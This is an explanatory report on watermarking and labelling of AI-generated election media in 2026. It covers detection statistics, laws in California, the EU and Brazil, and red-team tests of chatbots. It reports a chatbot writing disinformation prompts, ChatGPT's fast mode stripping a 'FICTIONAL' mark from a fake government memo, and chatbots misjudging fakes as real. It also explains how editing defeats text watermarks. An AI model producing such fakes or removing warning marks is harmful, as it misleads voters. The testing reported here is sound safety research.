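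Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, would instead mark text from newly launched models wherever it offered Claude. It warned that text could carry the mark even if Claude had only proofread or translated something a person wrote. If a campaign volunteer writes a leaflet and has Claude translate it into Spanish, the translation could therefore test as AI text.

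It is unclear how far OpenAI had rolled out its text watermark by the US vote. In *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, updated on 6 November, Hamamoto (2026) could not confirm that the watermark had reached ChatGPT users in the EU. In any case, Americans who used ChatGPT to write about the midterms got no text watermark by default.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with several plausible choices for each. OpenAI's textGrain system adds a statistical signal to those choices, without special characters or visible marks.

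One well-known way to mark text uses a secret key. For each new token, the software combines the key with the previous token to divide the vocabulary in half, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose tokens from the "favoured" half. Readers don't notice, because a choice between words like "large" and "big" reads fine either way. A detector with the same key repeats the division at every step and counts the favoured tokens. In ordinary writing, about half the tokens are favoured by chance, while marked text has more. TextGrain may work differently in detail, but the same arithmetic explains most of its weaknesses.

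Suppose that 60 percent of the tokens in marked text are favoured, and that the detector may wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of unmarked passages. An unmarked passage of n tokens contains n/2 favoured tokens on average, with a typical spread (standard deviation) of √n/2. A marked passage of the same length averages 0.1n more. This gap grows in proportion to n, while the spread grows only with the square root of n, so longer passages are easier to tell apart.

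| Tokens in the passage | Average favoured tokens, unmarked | Average favoured tokens, marked | Count needed for a positive result | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 34 | 16% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 117 | 69% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 224 | 95% |

OpenAI's own figures follow a similar pattern. Rijo reported that in OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, also with a target of 1 percent false alarms, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95 percent of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). Detection was "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, where there is often only one right way to continue and the model has little room to vary its output.

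Replacing a quarter of the words in the 200-token example would lower the detection rate from 69 to about 23 percent. The new words are favoured only half the time, and each replacement also spoils the test for the next token, because the detector uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary. Only about 56 percent of the tokens (0.75 × 0.75) still carry the signal. OpenAI measured a detection rate of 17 percent after changes to a quarter of the words.

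Longer text can make up for some of the damage. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* describes a watermark that was still detectable after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, though detection took 800 tokens on average with a very strict limit on false alarms. People who paraphrase tend to keep some of the original phrases, and a long document retains enough of those phrases for the watermark to be detected.

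Deceptive election messages are often much shorter than that. "Voting has moved to Wednesday because of flooding" is eight words long, which is too short for anyone to reliably detect a statistical watermark. Translating or rewording a longer message would remove most of the signal. The technique looks better suited to essays and long articles than to the text messages and posts that might keep someone from voting.

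The permitted false alarms also become a problem at scale. If a researcher checked 10,000 posts of 200 tokens each, and 100 of them carried the watermark, the detector would, at OpenAI's rates, correctly flag 80 of those and wrongly flag 99 of the others. More than half of the flags would be false. These numbers make it easier to defend keeping the detector from the public, but doing so also means that a voter who receives a suspicious letter can't check it.

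A study for the European Commission (2026) called existing techniques for marking text promising. It judged them on how well they identify AI text and survive editing, how consistent and hard to forge they are, how easily people can check and interpret them, and whether one check could work across companies. According to OpenAI's own evidence, textGrain identifies long, unedited passages reasonably well but does poorly after editing. It can hardly score well on ease of checking while access to its detector is restricted.

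### California's AI Transparency Act

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required OpenAI to mark some of its output from 2 August 2026, during the midterm campaign. An amendment had delayed the start from 1 January. The act applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state. ChatGPT easily qualifies. The marking duties cover images, video and audio, but not text.

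A covered company must put a hidden disclosure in the media its system creates. The disclosure must give, as far as is feasible and reasonable, the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, directly or through a link. It must be detectable by the company's own detection tool and follow widely accepted industry standards. To the extent technically feasible, it must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove".

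Of OpenAI's two image marks, Content Credentials can hold all the details the law requires but are easy to lose, while SynthID is harder to remove but may not reveal the model or the time. Whether the pair satisfies the law probably depends on how a court reads "technically feasible". OpenAI's case for compliance is weaker for audio, which has only the watermark, unless the watermark contains an identifier that can be used to look up the missing details.

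The company must also offer users the option of a visible disclosure, which the law calls a "manifest" disclosure (unrelated to a C2PA manifest). It has to identify the content as AI-generated in a way a reasonable person would understand, and it too must be very hard to remove where that is feasible. OpenAI's advice to ask for "a visible OpenAI watermark" in the prompt meets this requirement only weakly, because a logo in a corner is easy to crop and someone who doesn't know the company may not realise what it means. OpenAI described this option only for images on its August help page. The equivalent for audio might be a spoken notice at the start of a recording.

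The compulsory hidden disclosure is more useful in an election than the visible label, because anyone trying to deceive people will leave the label off.

The third duty is a free public detection tool. It must:

- let people assess whether the company's system created or altered an image, video or audio recording;
- accept an upload or a web link;
- show any information it finds about the system that made the file, but no personal information;
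- work through an API as well as on a website.

The company must collect feedback on how well the tool works and may not keep uploaded files longer than necessary. It may restrict access to address demonstrable security risks, which could justify OpenAI's limits on repeated checks.

Several of OpenAI's measures match this list closely. Its public tool had checked images since May. OpenAI added audio checks and the API on 31 July, two days before the law took effect. It did not mention California in its notice that day, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

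Video is the most obvious gap. OpenAI's Sora models stayed available to developers until 24 September, more than seven weeks after the law took effect, but the checking tool never accepted video. The Sora app had closed in April, and the law might not have applied to the remaining developer service if it had fewer than a million monthly users. OpenAI published no user figure that would settle this.

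The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, but a deceived voter cannot. One continuous violation from 2 August to election day would have cost about $470,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much higher if a court counted each unmarked file separately.

The law also requires the maker of a covered system to oblige licensees, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add hidden disclosures. If the maker learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

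California's rules for social networks take effect on 1 January 2027, 59 days after the midterms. Platforms with more than two million monthly users must then look for standard provenance data in what people post and show users what they find. They may not knowingly strip that data where keeping it is technically feasible. These duties address the main weakness of Content Credentials since 2024, because an image could keep its signed record after someone uploads it. From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly provide ones that don't add the required disclosures.

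### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can read and detect. It covers text as well as images, video and audio, and it has no threshold of a million users. The European Commission published guidelines on the article on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before it took effect, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

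An amendment called the Digital Omnibus split the start of the marking duty into three dates, which the law firm Paul, Weiss lists:

- 2 August 2026 for new generative systems;
- 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market;
- 2 February 2027 for making the detection of different companies' watermarks work together.

On the day of the US vote, the duty applied to new systems but not yet to older ones. That distinction makes it hard to say which OpenAI products had to comply by then, since ChatGPT had been on the market for years while its models kept changing. Anthropic tied its own marking to models launched in the EU after 2 August. OpenAI announced its text watermark about eight weeks before the December deadline.

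If shared detection works as intended, a journalist with a suspicious recording should have fewer companies' detectors to go through.

Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), explains that the law applies to American companies whose output reaches people in the EU, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. That is a much bigger threat than California's daily penalty. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which generally asks them to combine several kinds of machine-readable mark. The code also asks organisations that use AI to label deepfakes and certain AI-written text.

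OpenAI has committed to the code. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, the code requires companies to mark text longer than 200 tokens and to forbid users from removing the watermark. The length threshold makes sense because detection works badly on shorter text, but it leaves out most text messages and social media posts. The ban on removal may require changes to OpenAI's terms, which in November explicitly banned removal only for customers of one synthetic voice feature.

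The Act could affect American voters indirectly, because companies often find it easier to build one system for everyone. OpenAI adds its image and audio marks worldwide, but it has shown with text that it can limit a mark to one region. If someone in the EU used ChatGPT to write long false articles about the midterms, the text might have been marked if the rollout had reached that user, but the same articles written in Ohio would not be.

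### The plan's promises and the law

By 3 November, California law required parts of OpenAI's voluntary election plan, and EU law required some of those parts for new systems.

| OpenAI measure | California by the vote | EU by the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks on images | Required | Required for new systems |
| Hidden marks on audio, added in July | Required | Required for new systems |
| Visible label on request | Required as an option for images, video and audio | Not part of the marking duty in Article 50(2) |
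| Free public checking tool | Required for images, video and audio | Marks had to be detectable for new systems |
| Checking through an API, added in July | Required | Shared detection due in February 2027 |
| Text watermark, announced in October | Not required | Required for new systems |
| Work with social networks on provenance | Platform duties due in January 2027 | Not part of the marking duty |
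| Support for the two Senate bills | Voluntary | Voluntary |

California passed its law in 2024, so when OpenAI published the plan, it already knew it would have to mark images and offer a checking tool within ten weeks. These two parts of the plan committed OpenAI to little extra for the autumn campaign, because it could not lawfully have dropped them in California before the vote. The company deserves some credit for acting early, since it had added signed metadata to images more than two years before the deadline and opened the image check in May rather than August.

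The offer to social networks was more of a choice, but it was also the vaguest part of the plan. The Senate bill on candidate deepfakes would have specifically addressed deceptive media, whereas both marking laws apply to honest and deceptive media alike. A fake robocall with a detectable watermark could meet the marking requirements.

### Brazil's rules for campaign material

In Brazil, which held its general election in October 2026, whoever is responsible for campaign material made or altered with AI must say so clearly and prominently and name the technology. The Superior Electoral Court, which runs the country's elections, added this requirement to its standing rules on campaign material in February 2024, through Resolution 23.732.

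Audio needs a notice at the start, a still picture needs a visible label, and printed material needs a notice on every page or side that contains AI images. Small improvements to picture or sound quality are exempt, as are logos and the customary montages that place a candidate beside supporters. The photographer who brightened the sky in a picture taken outside the polling station would probably not have to label it under this rule, even though OpenAI's tool could show that the picture had passed through ChatGPT.

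The court also banned deepfake audio and video that helps or harms a candidate, even if it is labeled and the person shown has given permission. A Brazilian campaign therefore can't use a clone of its own candidate's voice in a robocall, even with an announcement at the start that AI made it. Candidates who break the ban risk losing their registration or, if they have already won, their office, which is a far stronger deterrent than a $5,000 fine.

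The labelling duty falls on the people behind the campaign material, not on the company whose software they used. Social networks have separate duties to remove unlawful material and can be liable if they fail to act promptly. OpenAI's invisible marks would not satisfy the rule, because voters can't see or hear them. They could still help a rival campaign show the court that an unlabelled picture or recording came from an AI tool, if that tool was OpenAI's and the mark had survived.

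## Tests of ChatGPT's election images, February to October 2026

The Brennan Center, the law and policy institute that had followed up on the Munich accord, tested whether popular AI tools would make fake election media and whether chatbots could recognise it. Its main study ran from February to August 2026. The center repeated two parts of the study before the midterms, publishing a new recognition test on 5 October and a new round of image requests on 22 October.

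Researchers first tested the text responses of six chatbots, using false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting taken from the profiles and posts of election deniers. All six rejected the claims even when pressed, Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The chatbots were less reliable on details. Anthropic's Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker was unlikely to rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) quoted the study's finding that half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

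### A hundred prompts from Grok

Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven co-authors, told Hendrix that to test the image tools, the team took false stories that come up in election after election and asked chatbots how to word a request for a convincing picture or recording. All the chatbots helped. When the team then asked for 100 ready-made prompts that would work in any tool, most refused, saying that they would be helping to spread disinformation. Grok, xAI's chatbot, warned that some of the prompts could lead to civil unrest but wrote them anyway, pointing out that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. In a later run, it wrote the prompts without giving that reason.

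The other chatbots' refusals therefore made little difference, because a prompt from Grok works just as well in ChatGPT. Every tool the team tried, including six image generators, produced convincing fakes. One image showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools added persuasive details that nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials.

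Ahmed wrote that ChatGPT made realistic fakes only "occasionally" in this first round. Norden said every tool had produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, which is too vague to rank the tools. A rule against depicting public figures would not have stopped these scenes or the torn-ballot videos that NewsGuard made with Sora.

### The Homeland Security memo

ChatGPT has a fast version that answers almost instantly and a slower one that works through a request first. The researchers asked the slower version for a Department of Homeland Security memo suggesting a cover-up of fraud in the 2024 election. It declined, but offered to make a memo with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" mark across it. Norden told Hendrix that it also suggested changing the agency's name to the "Department of Hypothetical Security".

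The researchers accepted the offer. When they later asked the two versions to remove the mark, the slower version refused, but the fast version complied and restored the real department's name.

The slower version refused to make a forgery but still did most of the work needed for one. Its refusal gave no protection because the user could take the result to a more permissive version of the same product. Ahmed notes that companies often reserve slower modes for paying customers, so the version with the weaker safeguard may well have been the one more people used.

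A visible mark was a sensible choice for this kind of fake. Someone who receives a supposedly leaked memo will probably read it before wondering which tool made it, and black text on a white page is among the hardest images to watermark invisibly.

When the researchers tried again in October, the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower version refused, so neither produced a document that could pass as real. Ahmed credits OpenAI with fixing the problem.

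### Why a chatbot can fail to recognise its own image

In the last part of the study, the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made. Some falsely connected a picture to a real event or credited it to a real photographer. A chatbot could therefore tell a voter that claims of mass ballot fraud are false, but also that a fake picture of ballot fraud is real.

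ChatGPT can fail to recognise a picture that carries OpenAI's own watermark, probably because looking at a picture and running a detector on it are separate operations. When a user uploads a picture, software converts the pixels into numbers that the language model processes together with the question. The model has learned from vast numbers of pictures and descriptions, so it can tell a ballot from an ordinary envelope and read a letterhead. But it has probably never learned to pick out the SynthID pattern. SynthID's separate decoder does that, and the chatbot's software would have to run it.

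Content Credentials raise a similar problem. They are in the file but not in the pixels, so a model that receives only the pixels can't read them.

In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, which covers the Brennan Center's second recognition test, Ahmed (2026) writes that "most chatbots aren't looking for" the digital labels that California's law requires. How ChatGPT in particular processes an upload has only been inferred.

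The researchers ran this second test after California's law took effect on 2 August, when chatbots should have had more marks to find. Only Google's Gemini improved. Norden said Gemini had looked at the metadata and used what it found. Google had also built a check for the SynthID watermark into Gemini, which may explain some of the improvement.

Gemini's answers had also become more cautious. They included whether it had found metadata identifying an image as AI-made. If it had found none, the answers presented that as one piece of information and included advice to look for other sources. OpenAI's checking tool responds in much the same way when it finds nothing.

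OpenAI could probably fix most of the problem for its own images by connecting ChatGPT to the two checks it already runs on its public page. Until it does, someone who asks the chatbot about a ChatGPT image may get a confident wrong answer when the checking tool would have given the right one. Images from other companies are harder to check. ChatGPT could read their Content Credentials, because the standard is open, but to check their watermarks it would need access to each company's private detector. Norden wants a common standard, or at least tools that work across companies.

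### The same requests in October

Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated the spring requests on six image generators for *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*. They found real safety improvements at only one company. This was evidently OpenAI, since Ahmed held up ChatGPT as the example for others. Convincing fakes had become easier to create with two of the generators, and the rest had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The title exaggerates a little, because it fits only two of the six.

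| Image generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic scenes of election fraud | Consistently drew them as cartoons |
| Google's Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its fakes | Made more realistic fakes with no visible watermark, only an invisible one |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

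Viewers could now see at a glance that ChatGPT's picture was not a photograph, but they could no longer tell by looking at Gemini's picture that AI had made it. Gemini's picture still had an invisible watermark that people could check for.

Repeating the same requests is a good way to find changes in a product, but image generators and their filters can respond differently to the same prompt from one attempt to the next. One refusal in April and one fake order in October might partly reflect chance, whereas ChatGPT's switch to cartoons was consistent across requests.

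Some tools carried out only part of a request instead of refusing it. When the researchers asked Runway's AI image generator for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which added the ballots when asked. Ahmed concluded that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a harmless substitute that anyone can reverse.

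### Stylization

ChatGPT's cartoons were deliberate. In an update to its election plan on 20 October, OpenAI said it was applying "image stylization" to requests for images that depict election interference or may discourage people from voting. The user gets an illustration, which OpenAI also calls "cartoonified", instead of a photorealistic picture. The company wanted to reduce the risk that people would mistake "an imagined scene" for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary.

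The Brennan Center contacted all the major AI companies the day it published its study in August, and Norden said they were receptive. The contact may have encouraged the change, but OpenAI did not mention the study in its update.

The main difference between stylization and OpenAI's hidden marks is that a voter can recognise a cartoon without any tool, but needs the right detector to benefit from a watermark. A cartoon still looks like a cartoon after someone screenshots, crops or heavily compresses it, so the warning survives the ordinary sharing that strips metadata.

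A cartoon gives less information than a mark, though. It can't show that OpenAI's tool, or any AI, made the picture, because a human illustrator could have drawn something similar. This hardly matters for the imaginary queue outside a polling station, because voters mainly need to know that the picture is not a photograph of a real queue, and they can see that.

The safeguard depends on OpenAI's system recognising what a request is for. The prompt "A huge queue outside a polling station, with people giving up and going home" should trigger it, but "A long line of tired people outside a school gym" may not, since it doesn't mention an election. The user can add the polling station later in a caption. OpenAI had acknowledged the same limit in its 2024 filter for Sora.

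Some honest users will also get cartoons they did not want. A trainer who needs a realistic picture of ballot tampering for a class of poll workers might have to use another tool or stage a photograph. That seems a minor inconvenience in the weeks before an election.

Stylizing an image does much less to prevent deception that relies on words. A cartoon poster that gives the wrong voting date could mislead people just as well as a realistic one, because real public notices often use illustrations. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it added that its bans on election interference and discouraging people from voting also apply to cartoons.

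Someone could also ask another company's image editor to make ChatGPT's cartoon photorealistic, and the Runway experiment suggests that this could work. But a person with access to such an editor could probably make the fake there from the start, so the more serious limit is that other companies' generators still accept requests for such fakes.

OpenAI gave no figures on how often stylization was triggered or missed, and did not say which of its products used it. The Brennan Center's results are for ChatGPT, and apps that use OpenAI's models through the API might behave differently.

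### NewsGuard's test of candidate images

Within days of the update, a second test produced a much worse result for OpenAI. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), dated 28 October, reports that in 80 percent of cases, OpenAI's new image generator produced disparaging images of midterm candidates that spread false claims about them.

The new generator was probably Images 2.5, which OpenAI had released on 8 September. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI promised more natural lighting and richer textures, which also help a fake pass as a photograph.

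NewsGuard and the Brennan Center tested different requests, which helps explain why NewsGuard's result seems to conflict with the Brennan Center's praise. The Brennan Center mostly asked for scenes and documents about how elections work, such as ballot stuffing and government memos. NewsGuard asked for pictures that would support false stories about particular candidates. A fake photograph of a candidate drunk at a party could damage the campaign, but it doesn't depict election interference or contain a message telling people not to vote, so on a plain reading of OpenAI's announcement it would not trigger stylization.

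Stylization, as OpenAI describes it, does not apply to most embarrassing pictures of candidates, which is enough to explain the difference. Other factors may also have contributed. NewsGuard may have run some of its requests before OpenAI had fully introduced stylization, and its analysts may have reworded requests after a refusal, as they did with Sora, which would raise the success rate.

ChatGPT had the opposite weakness in March 2024, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 election prompts on each of four image generators. According to WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*, ChatGPT Plus blocked every request for a picture of a candidate, but it did make misleading images of voters and ballots. Across the four tools, disinformation about voting was a more common failure than misleading images of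 candidates. Midjourney failed most often, in 65 percent of its runs.

NewsGuard also found OpenAI cautious that August, when it asked three image generators to illustrate 20 false claims related to major news. OpenAI's DALL·E produced 2 of the 20 images, Midjourney 9 and Grok 16. DALL·E refused requests that named public figures.

OpenAI relaxed its rules on images in 2025, when it launched a new generator in ChatGPT. Later that year, Columbia University's Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*, ChatGPT allowed about half of them, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. OpenAI applied much stricter rules to the same people in Sora, which it had just released as an app.

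A picture of a politician at a protest isn't necessarily deceptive. A magazine may want one as satire, and a blanket ban would block that along with smears. NewsGuard's October test is more troubling because NewsGuard requested images of false claims. OpenAI could have kept allowing pictures of candidates but had ChatGPT draw the damaging scenes as cartoons, as it had begun to do with ballot fraud.

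OpenAI's position on candidate deepfakes was rather awkward by the end of the campaign, because it supported the Senate bill against them while its own generator would usually make them. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since the bill would punish the person who spreads the image and not the company whose tool made it. But if ChatGPT refused to make the image, that person would at least have to get it some other way.

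Fact-checkers could still use the hidden marks to trace these pictures to OpenAI, as with the fake photograph of Mitch McConnell, but only after the pictures had started to spread, whereas stylization would have warned even the first viewers.

### What small prompt tests can measure

A test with a few dozen prompts can reveal that a safeguard fails. One usable fake memo was enough to show that ChatGPT's fast version would remove a warning that the slower version kept, and that OpenAI should fix this.

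Small tests can also detect large changes. NewsGuard's earlier tests of this kind used 20 false claims, or 30 for Google's Nano Banana Pro, which illustrated all 30 (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025). If the October test used 20, then 80 percent means 16 images, and the usual statistical margin puts the success rate for similar requests between about 58 and 92 percent. The 2 images out of 20 in 2024 give a range of about 3 to 30 percent. Chance alone would probably not explain a difference that large. The choice of claims could account for some of it, because the 2024 test covered news in general and the 2026 test focused on candidates.

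It is much harder to show with a small test that a safeguard works. If researchers made 100 varied requests for scenes of election fraud and got 100 cartoons, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that by early November people were making 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one request in 100,000 was for a scene of election fraud, there would be 40,000 such requests a week, and a 3 percent failure rate would let through 1,200 realistic fakes.

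The researchers also chose the requests themselves, so a rate of 80 percent does not mean that 80 percent of the people who tried to smear a candidate succeeded. Real users might give up after one refusal, or might be more persistent and inventive than a tester working through a list. The tests don't measure how many people made such requests. EconoTimes points out that responses to test prompts also can't show how many voters saw fake images or whether the images affected anyone's vote.

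Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November, the day after the midterms and a week after NewsGuard published its test. Only repeating the same requests could show whether the new model treats candidates differently from the previous one.

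## Platforms, voters and fabricated media in the autumn campaign

Fake pictures made with ChatGPT usually reach voters through social networks. OpenAI's marks can warn those voters only if the network checks for the marks and shows what it finds. In its May plan, OpenAI offered to work with social networks on this. Journalists had already tested how the networks handled marked files, and the networks did poorly.

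### How networks treated marked files

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora and confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). The newspaper then uploaded the video to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, a label that read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. Viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

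One clip can't establish a rate, but the same result on eight platforms is unlikely to be due to chance. The owners of YouTube, Facebook and LinkedIn had seats on C2PA's steering committee. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, so an image would have been a fairer test of those two.

The Washington Post also reported that the version of Sora for developers did not add Content Credentials. If that was still true in 2026, Sora clips made through other companies' apps before the API closed in September had no metadata for the networks to read.

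Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about 33 percent, as AI-generated. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label files from their own generators.

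In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every network except Instagram improved.

| Network | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made the file, the device that uploaded it and the social network. This was partly because companies recorded that a file was made with AI in different places. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a metadata field for how a picture was made. Meta AI writes "made with AI" directly in that field, and Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google put the same information inside a C2PA manifest. Pinterest could read OpenAI's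 version but not Google's.

OpenAI's images were therefore probably labelled more often on some networks than the averages suggest. If each of the three companies had supplied a third of the files, a network that labelled every file from two companies and none from the third would have scored 67 percent, as LinkedIn and Pinterest both did. Instagram's rate is too low for differences between companies to explain much of it.

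Indicator had made its test posts itself, so it knew which were AI-generated. AI Forensics, a European research group, looked for synthetic images among the top search results on TikTok and Instagram. About half of those it found on TikTok had a label, compared with 23 percent on Instagram. The Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts, so the true rate could be from about 5 to 54 percent. On TikTok, creators' own disclosures were often buried in a long list of hashtags.

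Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that platforms sometimes used C2PA metadata only internally, without showing it to users. Those that do show it give different amounts of detail. According to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*, LinkedIn puts a small "CR" badge on images with verified credentials. Users who select the badge can see whether generative AI was involved, which software or camera produced the image, when, and who issued the credentials. Meta shows an "AI Info" label that leads to a shorter explanation.

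Indicator ran both audits before OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images, so the networks had only metadata to rely on. It is unclear whether any large network later obtained enough capacity on OpenAI's automated check to look for the watermark in ordinary posts. The audits also covered only public posts, although OpenAI had named messaging platforms among the main places where people come across AI media.

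### Labelling rules before and after the vote

Several networks tightened their rules in 2026. TikTok announced in July that it was joining C2PA's steering committee and expanding its AI detection (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). YouTube made its labels more prominent and began automatically labeling some photorealistic AI content that creators had not disclosed, according to *AI Labels Everywhere*, a guide for marketers (Satish M, 2026).

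Platforms treated advertising separately. Hutchinson (2026), in *Google adds AI creation disclosure for ads*, reported that Google would use SynthID to detect AI-made ads and label them automatically. In *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads*, Hutchinson (2026) reported that Meta updated its tags that month to cover ads made with outside AI tools as well as Meta's own. OpenAI's tools would count as outside tools under Meta's rule, but Meta would still need the advertiser to disclose the use of AI or some way to detect it.

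Other changes came too late for the midterms. On 10 November, a week after the vote, X's head of brand safety presented automated labels that would explain why a post was flagged and how its creator had used AI. X was still testing them, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). Creators could dispute a label, and X planned to train its detector on their replies. The labels would have been useful in October, when two of the campaign's fakes about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, first appeared on X.

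Meta made the biggest change on 2 December. Instagram already required users to label realistic AI media, but many ignored the rule. Instagram will now stop recommending posts in which it detects undisclosed AI, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*. Facebook adopted the same policy. It tells creators when it limits their reach, and restores that reach if they add the label or win a review. Repeat offenders face restrictions on their whole profile or page, Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*.

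Meta's approach doesn't punish honest users for leaving marks in place, because a campaign that posts an AI illustration and says so can still appear in recommendations. But people who want to deceive have as much reason as ever to strip the marks, because Meta can penalise only what it detects. Novak cites a July Reuters investigation in which Meta's software sometimes missed images made with the company's own tools.

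The rules could also affect real photographs. Instagram acknowledges that its systems will make mistakes and lets creators ask for a review. A few days of reduced reach is an annoyance for most users, but a review that ends after election day doesn't help a candidate who posted a genuine photograph on the last weekend of the campaign.

### What a label does to viewers

The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara of Britain's Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, who found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. But people still have to notice the label, and they may share the content anyway.

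During California's primary in June 2026, users of X, Facebook and Threads shared a picture of a blue-haired person holding several folded papers in front of a ballot box, and claimed it proved election fraud. The logo of Google's Gemini was visible in the bottom right corner, and the writing on the ballot box was misspelt. Tuquero (2026), in *This image of blue-haired 'California voter' is AI-generated*, confirmed with Gemini that the picture also had Google's invisible watermark. Some people who shared it may not have recognised the logo, while others may have seen it and not cared because the picture illustrated something they already believed. A clearer label would help the first group much more than the second.

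A video can also influence viewers who know it is fake. Someone who spends a minute watching a lifelike fake of a candidate say offensive things may come away disliking the candidate, even after reading that AI made the footage. This matters especially for attack ads, whose makers want to change how voters feel and may not need anyone to believe the footage is real. An experiment that tests only whether viewers understood the label would miss this effect.

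Viewers who are used to seeing AI labels may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. The reliability of that sign depends on what share of AI images the network labels. Suppose 160 of every 1,000 images on a network are AI-made and the network never labels a real photograph by mistake. At LinkedIn's labelling rate of 67 percent, about 6 percent of the unlabelled images would be AI-made. At Instagram's rate of 14 percent, about 14 percent would be, barely less than the 16 percent among all images.

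These estimates are probably too generous, because Indicator used generators from three large companies that take part in C2PA, and a forger can choose a tool that leaves no mark.

Novak raised a similar worry about the public SynthID detector that Google opened in October. When Novak uploaded an image made with xAI's Grok, which doesn't use SynthID, the site found no watermark. It rated the image "unlikely" to come from one of Google's SynthID partners and displayed a warning that another company's tool could have made it. This was accurate, but Novak expects plenty of people to notice only the missing watermark and conclude that the picture is real. Users also have to log in with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account, which may put off someone who only wants to check one picture.

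### Real recordings that people call fake

As fakes improve, real evidence becomes easier to deny. Adam Rose, who works on data integrity at the Starling Lab, a project of Stanford and the University of Southern California, gave The American Prospect several examples. In one, people dismissed genuine videos of Alex Pretti in a confrontation with officers days before he died in an encounter with immigration officers in Minneapolis.

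This single case can't show how often the tactic works, but the footage is known to be real, unlike the disputed Argentine recordings of 2023.

Detectors can make such denials more persuasive. An opponent could have presented one of the apparent false alarms that Full Fact investigated as neutral technical proof that the material was AI-generated.

Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, suggests that campaigns mark their own authentic photographs, videos and press releases. If a candidate's office signed a real video, reporters could check the signature when someone called the video fake. A missing signature could also help expose a forged press release, although it would prove little unless the campaign signed everything.

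Social networks that strip Content Credentials remove them from real photographs as well as fake ones, so voters would rarely see the campaign's signature in their feeds. The campaign would have to keep the signed original on its own website and direct people to it. That may be enough for a journalist, but few voters are likely to visit the site.

A candidate's denial is weak evidence on its own, because a guilty politician would deny a real recording too. When a damaging video of Talarico spread in October, his campaign's spokesperson blamed "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories". The evidence supports the campaign, but voters could not have known that from the statement.

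### Five fabrications from 2026

The table covers the picture from California's primary and four fabrications about Senate candidates. They are well-documented cases, not a representative sample.

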